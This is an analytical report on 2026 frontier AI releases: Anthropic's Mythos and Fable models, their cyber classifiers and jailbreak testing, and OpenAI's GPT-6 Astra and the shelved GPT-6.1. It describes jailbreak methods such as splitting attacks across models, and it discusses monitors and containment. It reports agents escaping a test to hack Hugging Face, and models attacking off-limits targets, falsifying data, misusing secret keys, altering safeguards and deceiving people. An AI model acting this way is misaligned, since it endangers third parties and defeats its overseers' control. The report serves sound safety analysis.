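On 7 April 2026, six weeks after version 3.0 of its policy took effect, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had built. It offered the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software. Nine weeks later, it released a slightly stronger model to the public as Claude Fable 5. The main danger from both models was cyberattacks, for which the policy had no threshold.

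### The model Anthropic held back

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. The company therefore reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours before giving staff wide access, a step it had never taken before, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect.

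A day is very short for such a review. Anthropic later said that early internal versions of the model had acted recklessly, and that the company had found problems in its safety processes only after staff began using the model.

Working without human help in tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers did not know about. The table compares it with later models, all tested without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds for the public. The Firefox test starts from known crashes and leaves out some of the browser's defences. ExploitBench uses known flaws in the engine that runs code in Chrome. In the open-source test, the model has to find a flaw by itself in fully patched software.

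| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on Firefox, share of 250 trials | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| ExploitBench, average steps completed out of 16 | 5.56 | 9.90 | 10.75 | 12.61 |
| Open-source test, targets with the top score out of about 830 | 0 | 12 | 13 | 17 |

The UK AI Security Institute also tested the models on simulated networks. Mythos Preview was the only model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending these networks, so the results are weak evidence about well-guarded targets. But Mythos Preview outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model the institute had tested, so Anthropic could not have argued that general release would add little to what attackers already had.

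### Why no threshold applied

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic says that its decision to withhold the model was not based on the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company assessed four threats under the policy: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models, and automated research. It found that catastrophic risk remained low and expected the risk from novel weapons to stay low even after a general release. The policy would therefore have allowed Anthropic to release the model generally.

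Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, set no threshold for cyber operations. It listed them only as a capability to investigate and mentioned tiered access as a possible response. Models were much worse at hacking then, and a threshold was probably hard to write because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. Anthropic still had not written one when it rewrote the policy in 2026.

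Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, as the European code requires, and defines two tiers for them. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known methods of attack but still needs people for large operations. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and develops new offensive methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1, so the slightly weaker Mythos Preview presumably belonged there too.

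Mythos Preview would have received a different classification under OpenAI's rule. Anthropic's own description of the model closely matches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before external release.

Anthropic made its most cautious release decision of the year although no rule required it. This is to the company's credit, but it also meant that no rule specified what had to change before the public could use such a model.

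### Limited release as a third option

Developers had mostly written their rules around a choice between releasing a model and holding it back. Anthropic instead gave Mythos Preview a limited release, called Project Glasswing. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. They included Apple and Nvidia, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the project.

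Limited release is meant to let defenders repair some software flaws before attackers, who are looking for the same flaws, have an equally good tool. The head start is useful only until a comparable model becomes widely available, and only if the repairs reach users. Limited release also depends on the partners' security, since an attacker who stole a partner's account could use the model without the public safeguards.

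OpenAI had allowed for something similar in 2023, when it listed restricting a model to trusted users as a possible safeguard. Anthropic applied the idea to its most capable model and published a full system card, even though the public could not use the model.

### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for vetted biologists.

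| Version | Who can use it | Cybersecurity requests | Biology and chemistry requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone | Sent to a weaker model | Mostly sent to a weaker model |
| Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners | Vetted defenders of software and infrastructure | Answered | Safeguards stay on |
| Version for biologists | A small number of vetted researchers | Safeguards stay on | Answered |

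The cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. If the system blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Developers who build on Fable 5 get a refusal unless they set up the fallback themselves.

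Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, but the rate varied widely between users. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a biologist would see them constantly. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered one "sometimes comically" broad.

A fallback is more useful than a refusal to someone with a harmless question, and it gives an attacker only the abilities of a model already on sale. But the baseline is then Anthropic's own previous model, and that baseline can become more dangerous over time. Anthropic seems to have noticed this problem. In June it described the fallback as its most recent Opus model, but when it released Fable 5.1 in September, flagged requests still went to Opus 4.8. The newer Opus 5 had produced working attacks in 52.4% of the Firefox trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus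 4.8.

In April, Anthropic judged a model too dangerous to release to the public. In June, it released a model that was better at hacking. Since it could not have found the new model itself less dangerous, it was now judging the model together with its safeguards and the people allowed to use it. Anthropic accepted the same model for public use with the classifiers on, and for use by software defenders with some of them off.

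Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concludes that Fable 5 is no more useful for cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers consistently intervene. They flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, after an average of 27 turns. OpenAI had stopped basing release decisions on this kind of result in 2025, since real attackers rephrase their requests. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depended on how well the classifiers withstood deliberate attack, which the tests now had to establish. If the classifiers failed completely, an attacker would have a model that succeeded in 88.4% of the Firefox trials.

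### Attempts to break the safeguards

As with its biology classifiers, Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which here means jailbreaks that unlock most or all offensive cyber tasks. It let several groups try to find one before launch.

| Testers | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts; two narrow jailbreaks on simpler tasks |
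| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions; no jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of mostly simple tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One method of exploiting a Firefox flaw, which took five days to adapt to the launch version |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | Answers to single offensive questions within hours; some multi-step attacks after about two more days |

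No group found a universal jailbreak. But the 1,000 hours of bounty testing that Anthropic cited at launch came from the public competition, in which people attacked a different model. Anthropic acknowledges this in the system card, along with other limits. Participants could not automate their attacks through the developer interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and real attackers might do both.

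The private bounty tested the right model, but 2,000 failed submissions do not rule out a low success rate. If each had been an independent attempt, the result would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.15%, at which an attacker who tried 500 times would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic wants attacks to be slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, and does not claim that the classifiers are unbreakable. It now keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to help detect attacks.

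The British results are the most worrying because the institute was still making progress when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to hold for several days against top experts. The institute broke part of them within hours, although it could not reliably complete long attacks. It warned that its testing period was too short to compare Fable 5 fairly with other models.

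### Did the standard bend to commercial need?

Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to release a model of this class. Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*, and the company expected very high demand. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* reported that critics called the release a "commercially driven illusion of safety" and argued that classifiers only delay the underlying problem.

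Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could". She said greater confidence in the safeguards was the main reason for the timing.

The safeguards had improved a great deal. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. The automated attacker succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8, a difference that is hard to explain as marketing. Legitimate users bore much of the burden of Anthropic's hurry, because it blocked harmless requests that it could not yet separate from dangerous ones. Anthropic also sent most biology questions to a weaker model, which a company that simply wanted to sell more would not normally do. It later explained that waiting for a more precise biology classifier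 would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

But the launch date also limited the testing. The private bounty was brief, the British institute had not finished, and Anthropic had never said how much testing would be enough. In April it had promised only that the safeguards would be strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, and in June it decided for itself that they were. The company could have answered its critics better if it had set a pass mark in April, such as withstanding two weeks of attacks by the institute.

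Two of the classifiers serve Anthropic's commercial interests as well as safety. One blocks distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Fable's answers, and the other blocks work on building competing frontier models. Anthropic argues that rivals might otherwise release dangerous models without similar protections.

Critics have a more specific argument about biology. In May, Anthropic raised its threshold for novel weapons from significantly helping a team to replacing a scarce specialist. A few weeks later, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but could not replace most specialists. In one harmless exercise on crop disease, two of three teams of general biologists using the model beat all three teams that included specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below the new threshold, though it called this judgment much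 less clear than before. The model might well have crossed the old threshold. The revision does not seem to have weakened the safeguards for this release, since Anthropic added much broader biology safeguards anyway, but it allowed the company to report that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The charge that Anthropic lowered its standard is only partly right. The verdict changed after a real change in the safeguards, which were much stronger than those on Anthropic's earlier public models. But commercial need seems to have affected how much evidence the company collected before relying on them.

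### Three days on sale

Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. A more serious challenge followed on 12 June, when the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals, and because it could not check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

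Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and that in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

The comparison with weaker models is reasonable here because the safeguards were meant to withhold abilities that only Mythos-class models have. If the account is right, the researchers got past the classifiers without reaching those abilities. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a "safety margin", and argued that the bypass unlocked only requests within this margin.

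Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged ordinary programming work more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The episode was hard to settle partly because there was no agreed definition of a serious jailbreak. Anthropic then published a draft scale with four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

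### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for the new model or for Fable 5. This is a weaker claim than the one at launch. In Anthropic's example, a critical jailbreak works on many tasks, adds a lot of ability, and is easy to find and use, so a universal jailbreak that only a few experts could find might not count.

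The outside tests of Fable 5.1 were still encouraging. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing it and sent more than 6,500 requests, but did not find a universal jailbreak or produce a complete working attack with Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan, which also ran the bug bounties, used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful answers to two.

Trajectory Labs found a way to use Fable indirectly. Its testers split an attack into pieces that each looked educational or defensive, and had a weaker model supply the dangerous steps. They obtained working attacks in four sessions. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well alone, but does not report testing this for those sessions. If Fable did help, a classifier that judges each conversation separately would have trouble stopping this kind of attack. Williams and colleagues had warned that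 attackers might combine models in this way.

Anthropic has also narrowed what it tries to block. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. It still blocks the search for flaws in compiled programs. The change is sensible if most users of source code are defenders, but Fable 5.1 may now freely do some of what the Amazon researchers needed a workaround for in June. Fewer jailbreaks after such a change would not by themselves show that the safeguards had improved.

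The model behind the safeguards has meanwhile become more dangerous. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but said it was getting closer to Tier 2. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, again as one model in two forms. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Even if a safeguard fails as rarely as it did in June, each failure now exposes the public to a stronger model.

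More people can also get the version with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), security teams and life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through standing verification programmes. The model also powers Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes. Anthropic has offered Claude Security to all Enterprise customers since September, which lets them use some of the model's abilities without direct access to it.

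## OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra and shelving of GPT-6.1

Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks when the company held back Mythos Preview. OpenAI's framework had two, High and Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra might have reached Critical, a level it had never assigned to a model in any category. It released Astra to the public less than four weeks after raising the concern. Before the end of September, it also cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how that model behaved.

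### From the first alarm to release

Over the summer, OpenAI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face. Astra played no part in the attack, but after testing the model, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. This may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

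On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones went ahead to test the safeguards and the models' behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with the stance of Anthropic, which had insisted a few days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

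OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it told the public that Astra was Critical. It made that announcement on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and said in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra went on sale as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

The Hugging Face incident seems to have caused the training pause, while the threshold seems to have led to further restrictions on Astra and a later release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that the two-week pause followed the incident and gave it time to secure its training systems. A spokesperson also told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. However, Fortune also noted that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, and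 quoted the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

### Matching the evidence to the threshold

A model can reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity either by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems or by inventing new kinds of attack. OpenAI did not say which condition Astra met, but its summary of the finding closely follows the first.

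The table compares the wording of that condition with the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Irregular, a security lab, tested the model for OpenAI.

| Wording | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on unknown flaws | Astra escaped a browser's protections and ran code on the computer; it also took full control of an operating system from an ordinary account | OpenAI withheld the products' names, so outsiders cannot check the results |
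| Without human help | Experts supervised for safety and gave Astra no ideas | Experts found that the first browser build lacked some defences, and OpenAI asked Astra to try the official one |
| Many hardened, critical systems | One browser and one operating system in OpenAI's expert tests; browsers, phones and cloud databases in Irregular's | Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target |
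| Flaws of every severity | Irregular's results include severe flaws | No breakdown by severity |

In the expert tests, Astra had the software's source code, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. It took 29 hours to break the first version of the browser and another 12 to adapt its attack to the official release. It broke the operating system in less than 12 hours. These tests are the strongest evidence for the designation because they used real products and previously unreported flaws.

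Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is much weaker evidence. The test uses known flaws, and OpenAI suspected that some of them were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, and also discovered two flaws that were not in the test.

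Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest. A company that wanted to avoid declaring the threshold crossed could have argued that two products are not "many" and that the best-defended systems had withstood attack.

OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, and Anthropic's treatment of a similar model suggests that OpenAI could have chosen otherwise. Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average on CyScenarioBench, which tests long cyberattacks. Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, and Anthropic left it in the lower of its two cyber tiers. The two companies may have run the benchmark under different conditions.

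### What "sufficiently minimized" meant

OpenAI required Astra's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the same standard it had applied to ChatGPT agent a year earlier. The company's leadership decided that the safeguards met this standard after an internal Safeguards Report and a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

The report covered two ways Astra could cause a disaster. An attacker might use it, for instance to write a self-spreading attack on common software, disable industrial equipment or break into the international financial system. Or the model might do something harmful that nobody had asked for, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident had done.

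To defend against attackers, OpenAI mostly extended protections it already had. It had treated its best models as High for cybersecurity since February, and had added to its refusal training, classifiers and account checks with each launch. It trained Astra to refuse more reliably and set stricter limits for accounts that looked risky. The monitor that blocks dangerous answers performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5.

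OpenAI also gave users different levels of access, much as Anthropic had with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack with the standard safeguards, and 92% with the settings for Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI released the model generally, but at first only a small group of testers, including the US government, could use the advanced cyber abilities that had made it Critical.

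The main published numbers compare Astra with Sol.

| Test | Sol | Astra | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses requests for cyber help that use jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% | Fixed set of prompts; the model alone, without classifiers |
| Attacks an off-limits target planted in a hacking test | 56% | 0% | The hardest tasks from one test, in simulation, with no safeguards to stop the model |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags | Replays of tasks that OpenAI's own staff had set |

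The refusal test exaggerates how much safer Astra is than Sol, because other AI models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models and Sol was bound to do badly. Astra's own score is more convincing because half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train it. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. The classifiers should stop many of those requests, but OpenAI published no pass mark for the refusals or for the whole system. By contrast, the developer of model M decided before it knew the result that its classifier had to stop 95% of dangerous requests.

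Four private testing companies attacked the complete system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which consider how many blocked requests a jailbreak unlocks and how much it weakens the model. OpenAI's own automated attackers found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing attacks, but they had access to Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which no customer has. OpenAI added protections against those jailbreaks and kept testing.

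### Would Astra attack on its own?

The planted-target test was OpenAI's most direct answer to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier route to the answer in the surrounding infrastructure, which a well-behaved model should recognise as off limits. Sol took that route in more than half of the trials, while Astra never tried to. In a rerun later in September, Sol's rate was 59.6% and Astra's was still zero. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, though it does penalise cheating in training generally.

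A result of zero is impressive, but it covers only two planted services in one kind of task. The UK AI Security Institute got a different result in a related test, a simulated hacking exercise that seemed to have been left connected to the internet by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. That fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly.

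Astra often suspected that these exercises were simulations, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, the result is much less alarming. But the same doubt applies to tests in which Astra behaved well. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Because Astra so often mentioned that it was being tested, Apollo did not consider its low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

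The coding simulation is closer to ordinary work. It produced 34 serious flags for Astra, a rate of 0.063%, including cases in which the model used a secret key without permission and altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks are not a direct guide to what customers do, but even a low failure rate can lead to many failures when millions of people use an agent.

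In the system card, OpenAI says it is confident in releasing Astra because the model is more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. But Sol attacked the planted target in 56% of trials, and the comparison leaves out how much harm each failure could cause. Astra broke into ten of 22 targets modelled on software in OpenAI's internal systems, while Sol broke into one, though OpenAI has further layers of protection behind that software. Halving the number of serious failures does not halve the risk if the remaining ones can do far more damage.

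Monitoring is supposed to catch what training misses. OpenAI estimated in August that its new internal monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the work it watched. The estimate applies to training and evaluation inside the company, and the figure varies a lot between tasks. If a monitor detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

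OpenAI gave customers' agents a similar monitor, which can pause or end a task. It runs alongside the agent, so some harm can happen before it intervenes, and it cannot automatically stop every kind of request that software developers send. Astra's reasoning also gives monitors less evidence of misbehaviour than Sol's did. OpenAI says it will not let this evidence decline further beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned.

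### A working rule or an elastic one?

OpenAI released its first Critical model 27 days after the first alarm. The company's initial response is the strongest evidence that the rule worked. OpenAI announced publicly that it could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and it acted before it had proof. It then paused a significant number of workloads until they met the new security standard, which OpenAI says cost it a great deal and delayed its research. It also warned customers that the safeguards would interrupt some legitimate work. OpenAI would have had little reason to take these steps if it had treated the threshold as a formality.

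The speed alone is not suspicious, because OpenAI had already been building cyber safeguards for months by 7 August. If its protections were good by September, waiting longer would have kept a useful tool from defenders for no benefit. Outsiders cannot tell how much the alarm delayed Astra, because OpenAI had not announced a planned release date.

The rule's standard for release looks flexible. As the April 2025 framework allowed, OpenAI specified the safeguards for a Critical model while a valuable one was awaiting release, and judged for itself whether it had met them. On 7 August, it announced the possible crossing of the Critical threshold and listed new security controls. Work that met those controls could continue. OpenAI had already decided that the safeguards were sufficient by the time it formally called Astra Critical, so it never publicly described the model as both Critical and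 not yet safe to release.

This also makes the cautious reading of the threshold less of a burden than it seems. Calling Astra Critical did not stop its release, but committed OpenAI to protections it had already built and wanted to advertise. This fits Anthropic's argument about incentives, since a developer finds it easier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold when it can meet the requirements that follow.

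Nobody outside OpenAI could say what test result would have kept Astra off the market in September. For example, it was unclear what the framework would have required if the refusal rate had been 80%, or if Astra had attacked the planted target in 5% of trials. The framework specified when OpenAI had to address a risk but left it more room to decide when it had done enough. This looser standard could still block a release, as it did in OpenAI's next decision, to shelve GPT-6.1.

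### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the launch, OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

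*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the new version was supposed to be much better at working without human help. This made its faults more serious, because a user who reads every answer can catch a chatbot's false claim but has little to check when an agent works alone for hours and then misreports what it did. Such agents were a major part of OpenAI's plans. On 29 September, the day after it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI added a section to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on that model.

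None of the three categories in the Preparedness Framework covers deception or overstepping a task, but OpenAI had linked alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend) to cybersecurity. It had written on 1 September that a model with Astra's hacking abilities needs "a very high standard for alignment", because the model could cause serious harm even if no attacker were using it. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably at least as good at hacking. By this reasoning, alignment had become a condition of release for any model at the Critical level.

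The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is better evidence of a working safety standard than the release of GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. The loss was limited, however, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and OpenAI had released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before the cancellation. Withholding a model while a rival was clearly ahead would be a harder test.

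OpenAI described the behaviour that failed, but it also does not appear to have published a pass mark. It may require each model to behave at least as well as the last. Such a rule would tighten over time, unlike the comparisons with previous models that let total risk grow with each release. But a model could pass by improving on a bad predecessor, and a company could be tempted to compare a new model with whichever older one made it look best. A fixed limit on how often a model may deceive its users in an agreed test would avoid both problems.

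A shelved model also remains inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe whether a model was internal or released to users. Since August, OpenAI had required Astra models to go through a period of restricted use and pass an alignment test before staff could use them widely. A model that deceives researchers may be more dangerous inside the company than in public, because staff can give it access to the systems that train and monitor its successors.

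### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. From September until around the launch, it announced several changes to how it builds and checks its models.

In September, OpenAI issued guidelines on safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers had mostly discussed safety cases for finished models. A safety case for training is harder to make because the model does not exist yet, so the developer has no test results for it. The argument has to depend on what smaller runs have shown and on whether the surrounding systems would contain the model if it behaved badly.

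OpenAI had faced this problem in August. It held back its largest run while it used smaller ones to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. It also strengthened the barriers around its research systems so that breaking into one service would not by itself give a model access to the internet. This work could form part of a safety case, but when OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, it announced only that new requirements were in place.

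Suppose a developer argues in writing that a training run is safe because the model cannot reach the internet, a monitor would notice if it did, and staff could then stop it. An outsider could challenge each step. The barrier might have a flaw that the new model is good enough to find, or the monitor might have been tested only on weaker models. Staff would also know to stop the run if any step turned out to be false, because the case for continuing depends on all of them. The written argument does little good if the only people who read it want the run to proceed.

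On 16 November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that will evaluate OpenAI's model alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The programme has procedures for settling disputes and publishing results, and rules on conflicts of interest. Apollo had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra in September, so longer and closer access could answer questions that those tests could not. But the programme began too late to have had much influence on GPT-6.2 Astra.

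Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. When staff use the models, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and when customers use them, it adds protection against misuse. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training runs without an internet connection during the research stage, and that work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

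Those rules respond to the Hugging Face incident. In August, staff had up to half an hour to decide whether an alarm was false before they were expected to pause the work. An automatic stop removes that delay for the most obvious kind of escape. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so they do not help if nobody has noticed a problem.

OpenAI said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Seven weeks is still a short time to correct a model's tendency to deceive, and better containment would not correct it. The new measures make OpenAI more likely to catch a badly behaved model and limit the damage. To show that GPT-6.2 Astra was more honest than the model it replaced, OpenAI would have to compare the two on the same tests.

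### The framework OpenAI promised

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as deployment, but it set no date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described the planned change as a rewrite. OpenAI still applied the 2025 thresholds in the GPT-6 Astra system card, and no new version of the framework seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows other products of the same effort, including Control Room, a system announced on 9 November for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

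OpenAI has good reasons not to rush a framework. It learned a great deal between August and November, and a framework written in the week of the Hugging Face incident might already have needed replacing. It has also said it wants compatible international standards for when development should slow or stop, which could affect the framework.

But the delay leaves OpenAI's most important new requirements spread across blog posts, guidelines and a system card. Someone who read only the Preparedness Framework would not learn that OpenAI had cancelled a model for deceiving people, or what a future model has to do to avoid being cancelled. Where the requirements appear also matters under California's law, because OpenAI could argue that documents outside its published framework only describe current practice and that it is free to change them.

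## Government testing before release in Britain and the United States

OpenAI itself decided that GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to sell and that GPT-6.1 Astra was not. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra but had no power over the decision. Government testers in Britain and the United States have lacked that power since their first tests. In June 2026, however, the American government began restricting models before it had finished writing a process for reviewing them.

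The testing goes back to November 2023, when leading developers agreed at an international AI safety summit hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park that governments should help test models before release. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, known as UK AISI and US AISI. UK AISI later reported "real engagement" from the leading companies, and US AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

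### What the testers get

UK AISI tests whether a model could help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks, how well it acts on its own, and how well its safeguards work. Testers give the model sets of questions, have it carry out tasks as an agent, and ask scientists to probe it in conversation.

How much the testers learn depends partly on whether the developer gives them a version that rarely refuses. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post about the Anthropic model of that name, argued that UK AISI had probably received very shallow access. The post inferred this mainly from Anthropic's silence on the point, which is thin evidence, but it also noted that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Access seems to have improved since. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that developers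 frequently give the American institute models with reduced or removed safeguards. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the institute's parent body.)

Developers see the results of government tests first, and the public may wait weeks for them. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and US AISI (2024) published its technical report, which also covered the model's safeguards, on 19 November. OpenAI released its o1 model on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings 13 days later. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned the government tests but left out the results.

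Neither institute can stop a release. Developers take part voluntarily, and a company that dislikes a result can go ahead anyway.

### The joint test of o1

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each ran their own tests of o1 and compared it with models already on the market. Staff first tried the tests on a small set of tasks, looked for faults that might be holding the model back, and adjusted their prompts and software. They repeated this before the final run. They had "a limited period" with the model and did not disclose how long.

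The main American hacking test used 40 puzzles from public competitions. To solve one, the model had to find a hidden piece of text using standard security tools on an isolated virtual computer, with a limit of 100 messages. It had ten attempts at each puzzle. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the transcripts. The British institute used 47 challenges and kept 32 of them private.

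| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles solved at least once in ten attempts | US | 45% | 35% |
| Same puzzles, average success on a single attempt | US | 35% | 30% |
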